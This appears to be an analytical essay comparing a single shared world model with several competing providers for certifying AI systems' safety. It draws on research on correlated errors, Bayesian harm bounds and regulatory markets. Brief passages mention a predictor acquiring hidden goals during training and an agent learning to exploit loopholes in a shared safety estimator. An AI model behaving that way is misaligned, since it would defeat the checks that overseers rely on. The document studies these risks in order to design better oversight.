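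Bommasani and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence that sharing training data raises H. Using a dataset of 1,000 German credit contracts, they trained one model to predict whether a loan was a good risk and another to predict whether it exceeded a certain size. The two models learned either from the same contracts or from separate samples of the same pool. Models that shared contracts generally failed the same people more often, and the results were similar across two other datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical whether or not the models shared contracts, so an auditor who checked only each model's accuracy could not have told the two conditions apart.

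The results for shared base models were mixed. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues built detectors for earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The detectors trained from scratch failed on the same faces most often, although the researchers had expected this of the detectors built on CLIP, a large general-purpose image model. They suspect that the detectors trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid.

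Detectors that added a simple classifier to an unchanged CLIP model shared more failures than detectors that retrained all of CLIP. The same was true of text classifiers built on a language model. But the proportion of shared parameters predicted shared failures poorly. One light retraining method left 99.92% of the language model's parameters unchanged, yet its classifiers shared failures about as much as fully retrained ones.

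A list of which providers started from the same base model is useful, but it isn't enough to determine how much their errors overlap. Two providers that train from scratch on the same narrow records of past weather could share more errors than two that thoroughly retrain the same broad model. To measure the overlap, a regulator would have to compare the providers' errors directly.

### What deployed systems do

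*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared the errors of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The tasks were reading emotions from faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The data came from an audit by Chen and colleagues (2022), who ran three companies' systems for each task on the same test cases, using eleven datasets in all. On every dataset, the three systems all got the same case wrong more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

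The table shows five of the datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates, so they are only approximate where errors are rare.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | H | Share of the best system's errors that the other two also make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |
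| SHOP (text) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 43 | 50% |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 4 | 54% |
| IMDB (text) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |

H varies widely, mainly because it has more room to rise when errors are rare, so the last column is easier to compare. On most of the eleven datasets, both other systems also failed on about half of the cases the best system got wrong. If these were three certifiers, asking the other two would have caught the remaining half.

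The overlap also persisted as the products improved. Toups and colleagues looked at each case from 2020 to 2022 in which one of the audited systems became noticeably more accurate. On average, both other systems also made 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it did fix. On one set of texts, Amazon's system fixed 78 shared errors and introduced 78 new ones. If certification providers improve in the same way, they will be slowest to fix the errors they all share.

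The researchers could not establish why the errors overlap, because the companies disclose little about how they build their systems. Some cases are harder than others. All three systems were more likely to misread the same face when ten human labellers had disagreed about its expression, but they also all misread some faces on which nearly all the labellers agreed. A simple model with only easy and hard cases fits the data if about a quarter of the cases are three and a half times as error-prone as the average.

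People's errors aren't always independent either. When Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' overlap was more troubling because it was greatest on the darkest skin, where both models failed together about 8 percentage points more often than expected by chance. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly by skin tone.

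### One vendor, four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest field evidence on a single vendor. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it turned down 41.8% of the applications for a position.

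This arrangement closely resembles shared certification. The employers mostly had different models, just as companies would have their own safety specifications, but one vendor built all the models and used largely the same games.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each position had independently turned down the average 41.8% of applicants. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, also more than expected if decisions were independent. In a simulation on 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52 of the 495 models the researchers could run. But people don't apply everywhere. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions related to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

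Part of the excess may have nothing to do with the vendor, because an applicant who is unsuitable for most of the jobs would fail repeatedly even if a different vendor judged each application. The researchers address this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, most of which presumably did not share a vendor. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as would be expected if the firms' decisions were independent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the economists had deliberately made the applicants about equally attractive, which left less reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. The pymetrics data therefore show clearly that failures cluster when one vendor does the screening, but not how much of the clustering the vendor causes.

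An average can also hide a vendor's errors. In this data, the gaps between racial groups in recommendation rates stayed within the usual US guideline for detecting discrimination when all positions were combined. When the researchers examined each position separately, the gap for Black applicants fell outside the guideline in 10.6% of positions with enough data. A regulator who checked only a certification provider's overall error rate could similarly miss specific uses in which its model does badly.

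### The reply to the critics

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most thorough defence of monoculture. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. He and Hedden argue that the objection that monoculture shuts people out of jobs mostly fails, because the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A shared ranking also doesn't mean that every firm rejects the runner-up, who moves to the top of the list once the first firm has hired.

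Using several algorithms can also protect candidates less than one might expect. Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates. If both use the same random ranking, a given candidate is left jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each uses its own independent random ranking, the candidate is left jobless in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also one in three. A candidate can miss out under separate rankings even when both firms rank them second.

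Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent opinions more seriously, but they argue that it is limited if firms are free to choose their rankings. They cite a bound from *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper). When each firm picks the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. The bound holds for any number of firms and rankings, and no better general bound is possible. Hedden and Raghavan expect the real loss to be much smaller, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom all the others have overlooked.

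They also point out that the advantage of separate algorithms depends on their errors being independent, and neither people nor algorithms make independent errors. A monoculture can combine many algorithms into one, which in their simulations matched or beat keeping them separate.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may learn too little. Suppose users choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever has done better so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, everyone abandons it, and no new data arrive to correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, one group that shares all its data is more likely to misidentify the better option than several groups that each learn from their own. If a single group gets stuck on the worse option 10% of the time, three independent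 groups would all get stuck on it only 0.1% of the time. Once each option has at least one group settled on it, an observer with access to all the data can tell which is better.

In their simulations of 1,000 choices between two options, the single group did consistently worse, and adding more separate groups reduced the failures further. They then simulated a job market with 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Because firms cannot all hire the same person, some have to try candidates they rank lower, which generates information even under monoculture. Separate algorithms still led to better hires over the whole period and a more accurate final estimate of who the best candidates were, for every number of firms tested. Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms do some deliberate experimenting, which reduces the problem.

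### Why certificates behave differently from jobs

A regulator can certify every system below the permitted harm bound, so certifying a grid controller does not prevent a delivery robot from being certified. Hedden and Raghavan agree that separate algorithms would exclude fewer people under a rule like this, where everyone above a fixed score succeeds. They set the rule aside for hiring because it would mean that using more algorithms creates more jobs. That objection does not apply to certificates, so their main answer to the worry about exclusion does not apply either. If the only provider uses a world model that wrongly fails 5% of safe systems, those systems are shut out of the market. If three providers each had that error rate, their errors were independent, and one certificate were enough, only about 0.01% of safe systems would fail everywhere.

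Scarcity also limits how far a market can converge on one choice. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari simulated 50 AI agents that booked freight from 20 carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of the requests went to the same carrier. When that carrier ran out of capacity and raised its prices, the agents spread their requests across more carriers. A certification provider can serve another customer at little extra cost, so it would probably never have to turn customers away for lack of capacity.

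The more serious difference between hiring and certification is which error causes the most harm. In hiring, the main concern is people whom every employer wrongly rejects, and a second opinion helps them. In certification, the worst error is passing a dangerous system, and a second opinion can give its developer another chance to get it passed. Suppose that each provider wrongly passes 1% of unsafe systems, that their errors are independent, and that a developer may apply to as many providers as it likes. With three providers, about 3% of unsafe systems could get a certificate from at least one, and with ten providers, nearly 10% could.

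This is the opposite of the result in Peng and Garg's model. Counting each applicant's highest score works well in hiring because the number of jobs is fixed, so more scores raise the cutoff. A safety threshold doesn't rise in this way, so each additional provider gives an unsafe system another chance to pass. If the regulator instead required every system to pass with two providers, the 1% would fall to 0.01%. The rule for combining the providers' answers therefore matters at least as much as the number of providers, and the general argument for a plurality of algorithms in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) can settle only part of the question here.

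The hiring studies also involve a different form of shared failure. They mostly measure how many decision-makers fail one person, whereas the concern with a single world model is how many systems one mistake affects. The people harmed may have no connection beyond living through the same heatwave. H can describe both forms, but a low value for one does not mean the other is low. For example, three providers might rarely miss the same hazard, but any hazard one of them missed would still put all of its customers at risk.

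The bound on losses doesn't carry over to a shared world model either. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to have them in the right order than the wrong one. They show that if rankings can violate this condition to any degree, losses can be arbitrarily large. A blind spot in the world model violates it systematically. For example, two grid controllers might differ only in whether they keep a reserve for a week without imported electricity. If the world model omits continent-wide heatwaves, the controller without the reserve looks just as safe and is cheaper to run, so a buyer who relies on the model will choose the wrong one every time.

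Their bound also counts only the firms' gains. That is reasonable for hiring, because a firm that hires badly suffers most of the harm itself. But a developer with a false certificate can sell its product while much of the harm falls on patients, pedestrians or households without power. This weakens the market pressure that Hedden and Raghavan rely on. An employer profits from independent information that reveals an overlooked candidate, but a developer has little reason to pay for an independent world model that might reveal a hazard in its own product, unless the law makes it liable for the damage.

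The finding about learning carries over, but only to cases where the shared world model is too cautious. If it rejects a safe type of system, nobody deploys that type, so no data show that it was safe. Several providers would be less likely to all make the same mistake, and a regulator could also allow small trials of rejected systems, such as a few delivery robots in one district. If the model is too permissive, the systems go into use and eventually produce data that reveal the error, but in the heatwave example those data come from blackouts.

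## The case for one shared world model

A regulator who understands clustered failures could still reasonably choose a single world model if it is much more accurate than the separate models it replaces, or if those models would have made mostly the same mistakes anyway.

The two conditions work together. In the earlier comparison, damage grew with the square of the number of failures, and 100 separate models with independent 2% risks did better (about 6 units of expected damage) than a shared model with a 1% risk (100 units). But suppose half of each separate model's risk comes from a cause that affects all of them, such as a gap in the public weather records. There is then a 1% chance that all 100 certificates are false, which contributes 100 units, and the independent errors add about 2. The separate models now do slightly worse than the shared one, and they cost far more to build. If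 damage is instead proportional to the number of failures, the shared model is better whenever it is more accurate.

### What pooling buys

Pooled data helps most with hazards that are rare for any one company. Suppose a sensor fault makes delivery robots misjudge kerbs about once in 1,000 robot-years, and the companies have logged 3,000 robot-years between them. A provider that holds all the logs has a 5% chance of having no record of the fault. If ten providers each hold a tenth of the logs, each has a 74% chance of having none. Pooling helps much less with continent-wide heatwaves, which affect every robot in the same summer. Providers could also share their logs without merging, though their models would then be trained on the same records.

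Sharing one model also concentrates scrutiny. Suppose a country has 60 people who can audit a world model, and each has a 5% chance of spotting a particular gap. If all 60 study one model, there is about a 95% chance that somebody spots the gap. If they divide into groups of five and study twelve models, each group has about a 23% chance of spotting a particular gap in its model. This assumes that the auditors work independently, which favors the single model, since people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

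This matters more if, as Ammann expects, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that humans audit, because a world model is the largest set of assumptions behind a certificate. ARIA is funding tools to help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If everyone relies on one model, each finding helps everyone. ARIA also wants outsiders to examine its open-source toolkit, and a regulator could require a shared world model to be equally open.

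A repair to a shared model also reaches more systems. ARIA's planned infrastructure would store certificates next to the world models they depend on, along with counterexamples to the certificates that fail. If a missing hazard were added to a shared model, the provider could rerun all 100 verifications against the corrected version. With ten providers, somebody would first have to find out which of the ten models had the same gap. Faults may also be easier to notice in one shared model, as Hedden and Raghavan suggest for discrimination in hiring.

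Harm bounds from one model can also be added up. If 100 systems each have at most a one in ten thousand chance of causing harm, the chance that any of them causes harm is at most one in a hundred, even if their failures are linked. A regulator who wants to cap a country's total risk from AI systems needs sums like this. The sum makes sense only if every bound holds relative to the same model.

### A shared language is a smaller step

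ARIA's programme is sometimes close to this position, but it aims to share a way of writing models, not a single model. Engineers now use different mathematical languages for different things, such as differential equations for power flow and probabilistic graphs for the spread of a disease. Ammann wants one "common substrate" to hold all of these. An engineer could then join a weather model to a model of the transmission network and to the neural network that controls it, and reason about the whole.

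Ammann compares ARIA's aim of a common modelling language to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of SQL, the standard database language. Banks and hospitals both use SQL but keep different records in it. A common modelling language would likewise provide comparable formats, reusable parts and common audit tools while allowing several world models. ARIA's aim therefore supports some of the case for sharing, but it doesn't require everyone to use the same world model.

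### Many theories inside one model

The best argument for a single world model is that it can hold many theories of the world. A Bayesian model, such as the one planned for Scientist AI, gives each theory a weight. It updates the weights by multiplying each one by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescaling them to add up to one.

The three theories about the power grid from the earlier example show how this works. The starting weights and the fit to the data are invented:

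| Theory | Starting weight | Probability it gave to the data | Product | Weight after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand patterns | 50% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 70% |
| More frequent regional heatwaves | 40% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Continent-wide heatwaves | 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column. The data halved the weight of the heatwave theory. A theory's weight falls to zero only if the theory ruled out something that then happened.

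If three providers each believed one of these theories, the first would put the grid controller's chance of causing serious harm at 0.1%, the second at 1% and the third at 40%. A developer free to choose would go to the first. If one model includes all three theories, every developer has to face the heatwave theory, so in this case the single provider offers more protection than the three competitors.

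### The harm bound

The protection depends on how the model combines its theories. If it averages them, a theory with a small weight has little effect on the result. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a more cautious rule that uses the worst prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

They illustrate it with a committee of wise people who hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the proof has to show which ones the committee can safely ignore:

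1. Each new observation multiplies a theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, divided by the probability the whole model gave it. Let W be one divided by the weight of the true theory. Each observation then multiplies W by the inverse ratio, the model's probability divided by the true theory's.
2. Observations turn up as often as the true theory says they will. To average the multiplier, weight each possible value by the true theory's probability. That probability cancels, leaving the sum of the model's own probabilities, which is at most 1. So W does not grow on average.
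3. A positive quantity that does not grow on average can rarely become large. The chance that W ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price: if it rose tenfold more often than that, buying the share would make money on average. In general, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting weight is at most δ.
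4. Rank the theories by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The combined weight can't exceed 1, so if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. Take the highest estimate of harm on the list. Whenever the true theory is on the list, the true probability of harm is no higher than this.

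In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), over the theories kept

The result holds at all times simultaneously, so a provider can keep updating the model without weakening the guarantee. It also doesn't require independent observations, which matters because the state of a power grid in July depends on what happened in June.

A simpler version applies when the observations are independent draws from an unchanging world. After enough data, the provider can multiply each theory's weight by its estimate of harm, find the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's estimate as the upper limit. In the grid example, the heatwave theory has the largest product, 5% × 40%. The proof shows that some amount of data is enough, but not how much.

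### The bound on the power grid

Suppose the provider wants the guarantee to hold with 90% probability, so δ is 10%. The heatwave theory started with a weight of 10%, so α has to be below 10% × 10%, or 1%. Say the provider sets α at 0.9%. The heatwave theory's current weight of 5% is above that, so it stays on the list with the other two. The harm bound is 40%, so the controller fails the 1% harm limit.

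Averaging gave 2.32% in the earlier calculation, so the controller failed under that rule too. The two rules give different results when the evidence for heatwaves gets weaker. Suppose more quiet summers cut the probability of the heatwave theory to 1%, with 74% and 25% on the other two. The average falls to about 0.72%, and the controller passes. Under the cautious rule, the controller still fails because the heatwave theory remains on the list and keeps the bound at 40%.

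The result is sensitive to α. If α is 10%, the model drops the heatwave theory even at its original weight of 5%, the bound falls to 1%, and the controller narrowly passes. The guarantee then doesn't cover a world in which the heatwave theory is true, because α is larger than that theory's starting weight. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the provider has to set α low enough to cover the least likely theory it wants to include.

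The α needed to cover a hazard could be very low. Scientist AI's starting weights fall as theories get longer, and a hazard that takes 20 more bits to describe starts with about a millionth of the weight. Covering that hazard requires an α about a million times smaller, which also lets in many far-fetched theories, some of which will predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and note that some simple theories may survive any amount of data while wrongly treating safe actions as harmful.

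The trade-off appears in the paper's experiment, where an agent plays a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a payout goes above a limit, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which features of a lever make it pay, so a 90% guarantee would need an α below about one in ten thousand. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so agents rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging.

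One of the 1,024 theories was always true, so the experiment tested how a model handles uncertainty among known possibilities, but not how it handles a possibility it has missed.

### Combining separately built models

A provider could also add variety to a shared model by combining several models built by different teams into an ensemble that gives one answer. Hedden and Raghavan tested this approach in hiring simulations.

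Each run had 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Algorithms estimated these values with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5. Hedden and Raghavan compared three arrangements:

- All firms use one algorithm, with a single estimate of each candidate.
- Each firm uses its own algorithm, with independent errors.
- All firms use the average of the estimates that the separate algorithms would have given.

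The simulations had firms hire either one after another or at the same time, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The shared average did best in all cases, followed closely by separate algorithms, with the ordinary single algorithm further back. The shared average did best because it used all the information in every hiring decision, while a firm with its own algorithm used only a small part of it.

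This is good evidence that monoculture among users doesn't have to mean a poor model. The size of the benefit depends on how independent the errors are, though. If 25 algorithms each have an error of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has an error of 0.1. If half of the error variance were common to all 25, the average would have an error of about 0.36, and adding more algorithms would hardly help.

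An ensemble also gives up the main saving from sharing one model, because somebody has to build the separate models before a provider can combine them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would happen in practice, because collecting data and building models is expensive and a central designer may not think each extra source of information is worth its cost. A regulator who wanted an ensemble of world models would probably have to pay for it or require it.

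The best way to combine the models also differs between hiring and certification. Averaging suits hiring, where the simulated errors were equally likely in either direction. Suppose ten world models judge a grid controller, nine put the chance of harm at 0.1%, and one puts it at 5%. The average is 0.59%, so the controller passes a 1% limit despite the one warning. Using the highest estimate, as in the harm bound, would fail the controller. But if each of the ten models wrongly failed 5% of safe systems, independently of the others, this rule would fail about 40% of safe systems.

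### What the theories still share

Taking the worst estimate, like averaging, can't account for a theory the model leaves out. If the grid model contains only the first two theories, the worst estimate is 1%, and the controller passes. The harm bound explicitly excludes this case by requiring the true theory to start with a weight above zero.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes the same condition and defends it by arguing that theories can be written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length, so they would include every known scientific model. This is a good defence of the ideal posterior, which a computer without limits would calculate. But a real system uses a neural network to propose a small number of possible explanations for each question, and a theory that the network never proposes effectively has no weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking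 for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. This might remove the need for one complete and correct theory, but they leave it to future work.

The theories inside one model also have several things in common:

- They all learn from the same data. Take one theory that expects a continent-wide heatwave once in 100 years and another that expects one in 10,000. Fifty quiet summers move the odds about 40% against the first. A single heatwave then moves them a hundredfold in its favour, but by that time the blackout has happened.
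- They all face the same prior, the rule that sets the starting weights. A preference for short theories counts against every complicated hazard at once, such as a failure that needs a heatwave, a software update and a strike in the same week.
- The same network estimates all of their weights, so a weakness in the network can distort many theories in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to make sure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator. One loophole in a shared estimator would work for every agent that it checks.
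- One organisation operates the model. It chooses α, the definition of harm and the date of the next update. If its customers complain that too many safe systems fail and it raises α, the protection drops for everybody on the same day.

Separate providers could differ in all of these, though nothing guarantees it. The claim that variety can exist within one model is therefore right about the uncertainty that the model already represents, but much weaker about the process that determines what it represents.

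### LawZero's safety case

LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that training will almost never produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. If this argument covered blind spots, one Scientist AI could safely certify many systems.

The argument sorts all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. It then proves a simple inequality:

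chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. In an invented example, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

LawZero's researchers expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it does not favour dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because severe harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, to severely harm 100 healthy users of a mental-health chatbot over 100 safety-critical turns each, a guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power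 of −20,000.

The researchers say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Adversarial testing could show that R is too large, but it can't certify that it is small.

The argument also covers only harm from hidden goals that a predictor might pick up in training, not deliberate misuse or uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It applies only to a single predictor and leaves open whether the guarantee holds when several interact. This last limit slightly favours monoculture, since nobody has yet extended the argument to rival providers whose predictors affect one another.

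The argument doesn't cover a shared blind spot, which produces matching errors without any intent because each error follows from the same omission. In the earlier example of 100 systems, the chance that all the certificates are false is 10^−200 if the errors are independent, and 1% if they all depend on one theory that the shared model may lack.

What the theorem says about such a case depends on where the omission is:

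- The posterior itself may underrate the hazard, because the records contain no continent-wide heatwave. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. A predictor that matches this posterior perfectly therefore counts as safe, even though the certificates are false. LawZero's researchers treat it as a separate and unsettled question whether the data let the posterior recognise the relevant hazards.
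- The posterior may include the hazard while the neural network fails to learn it. Such a predictor does count as dangerous, and the argument relies on its being rare. But a network can miss one theory far more easily than it can make 100 separate errors. An appendix allows for this in general terms: the estimate of rarity weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises. A hazard that hardly appears in the training data could well lie in such a direction.

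None of this weakens the argument that the model would not work against its users. If that argument holds, it removes one reason to distrust a single provider, which is a real advantage over certifying systems with an ordinary AI agent. But the argument sets aside honest mistakes, which matter most for monoculture.

### Rechecking a proof and rechecking a model

Supporters of a shared model can point to mathematics, where a large community relies on one system and still catches errors. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers confirmed it within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

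The community applied four tests. Experts had to confirm that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two independent tools had to confirm that the code proved that exact statement, and several independent programs had to accept the proof. The rechecking was quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language, checked the full exported proof in under half an hour.

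Even in mathematics, people who share one system protect themselves by using different checkers. The Lean community uses several because it does not fully trust its main one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the people who work on Lean hope a bug in one checker will be absent from the next. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and researchers found several in Lean's own checker and in others. People responded by building more checkers, now 36 in a public collection, including some with formal proofs of their own correctness.

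A certification regime could copy all of this for its proofs. Companies could share a proof format, and anyone who distrusted the provider could rerun the check with different software. A monoculture in proof checking would be fairly harmless, because rechecking a proof takes minutes and the standard for a valid proof is exact.

A proof checker gives the same answer on every computer about whether a proof's conclusion follows from its premises. It can't determine whether the premises describe the world, so a world model has no comparable standard of correctness. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, people had to judge whether the formal statement was the right one. They could do so because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. The corresponding statement for a power grid controller is harder to judge because it includes the weather, the machinery and the behaviour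 of millions of customers.

Observations can test a world model, and Ammann's programme includes run-time monitors that would compare incoming observations with the model and flag anomalies. But this test is slow for the hazards that matter most. To confirm, at 95% confidence, that a system's yearly chance of causing serious harm is below one in ten thousand, a regulator would need about 30,000 system-years without an accident. If a hazard affects every system at once, adding systems doesn't shorten the wait, and the regulator would need about 30,000 years without an accident.

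## The case for several competing providers

More data won't fix a blind spot in a shared world model. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, a model that keeps learning from independent observations settles on whichever of its theories comes closest to predicting the data. If none of a power-grid model's theories included continent-wide heatwaves, the model would therefore grow more confident every year in a theory that leaves them out. Any reason to doubt that theory would have to come from outside the model, and the obvious source is a second model built by other people.

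Supporters of having several providers can make four claims. An error in one model affects only the systems that depend on it. When two models disagree about the same system, people learn that at least one is wrong. Providers have a reason to look for faults in each other's models. And no single organisation's choice of data, thresholds and definitions of harm decides what counts as safe. How far each claim holds depends mostly on how the regulator uses the providers.

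### Arguments made for other uses

Most writers who argue for plurality have focused on subjects other than safety certificates. Jain and colleagues write about access to jobs, loans and housing. They use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must get through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to avoid. Jain and colleagues argue that society should loosen severe bottlenecks even when the decisions behind them are legitimate. If the law allowed only AI systems certified using one particular world model, that model would be a very severe bottleneck for AI developers.

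Jain and colleagues also consider whether plurality is needed in the components of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision-making processes, the decision-makers or the opportunities themselves. They conclude that only a plurality of opportunities is necessary, and that the rest matter only if they produce it. For example, ten employers can all run the same algorithm. In certification, separate companies, staff and data would likewise matter only if the providers missed different hazards. A regulator could check this by having two providers judge a set of systems it knows are unsafe, then calculating H, the measure of shared failure from Bommasani and colleagues.

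Jain and colleagues accept that a single algorithm could be pluralistic if it included some randomness, so that the same people didn't lose every time. That is reasonable when applicants are about equally good, but a certifier that decided at random would let some unsafe systems through, and their developers could keep applying until they were lucky. So the argument about access supports having several providers to protect developers whose safe systems one model wrongly refuses, but it does little to address blind spots.

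Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic make a proposal closer to certification. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they suggest that governments should license several private regulators for each use of AI and require every developer to buy the services of one. The government sets the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators work out how to achieve it. Developers can switch regulators. In principle, regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because one that misses the required outcome can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect this arrangement to attract investment into better methods of oversight and to make the government's job easier, since it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of the 1,000 companies it now has to supervise.

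The arrangement also spreads control over what counts as safe. In one of their examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness between demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's output, and one uses jury-like panels of people. One country licenses all seven, another licenses all but the one that uses panels, and a third licenses all but the three that audit only training data. The countries don't need to sign a treaty to do this. With world models, a country that distrusted one provider's treatment of heatwaves could refuse its certificates.

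Hadfield and Clark were writing about AI regulation in general, and one part of their scheme fits world models badly. A government can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting accidents, because they happen often enough. It can't judge a provider that promises a one in ten thousand yearly chance of serious harm this way, because confirming that figure would take about 30,000 accident-free system-years. The government would have to base the licence on an inspection of the provider's model or a comparison with other models.

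Legislatures have considered versions of this scheme. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 that would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five such organisations, Virginia has ordered a study, and a California bill, SB 813, failed. The essay opposes letting developers pick and pay their own certifiers. It prefers mandatory liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at risk.

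### Market splitting and cross-checking

A regulator can use two providers for market splitting, where each certifies a different share of the systems, or for cross-checking, where every system must pass with both. Regulatory markets mostly produce market splitting, since each developer needs only one regulator unless it wants to sell in a country that doesn't recognise the one it chose.

In the earlier example of 100 systems, one shared model with a 1% chance of error gave an expected damage of 100 units, because damage grew with the square of the number of failures.

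Suppose two independent models certify 50 systems each. An error in either one causes 50² = 2,500 units of damage, so the expected damage is 2 × 1% × 2,500 = 50 units, plus about half a unit for the small chance that both are wrong. But with two models that could fail, the chance of at least one error roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%.

If both models must approve every system, a false certificate is issued only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.01%, and the expected damage is 1 unit. If the second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, the chance is 0.5% and the expected damage is 50 units.

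| Arrangement | Chance of any false certificate | Chance that all 100 are false | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Market splitting, independent errors | 2% | 0.01% | about 50 |
| Market splitting, half of errors shared | 1.5% | 0.5% | 75 |
| Cross-checking, independent errors | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Cross-checking, half of errors shared | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50 |

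The expected damage is H under cross-checking and 50 + H/2 under market splitting. Cross-checking therefore prevents more damage unless H is 100, when the two providers have the same errors. Most of its advantage, however, comes from the independence of the providers' errors. An overlap of half is plausible, since Toups and colleagues found about that much among commercial AI systems.

The figure of 1 unit may be too high for models that are independent, because two models can be wrong about different things. If one omits continent-wide heatwaves and the other omits strikes, each will reject the systems that the other wrongly passes. Suppose there are ten possible hazards and each model has a 0.1% chance of omitting each one. The chance that both omit the same hazard is only about 0.001%, and the expected damage falls to 0.1 units. But some real hazards are harder to think of than others,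 and two teams are most likely to miss the same one when it is obscure.

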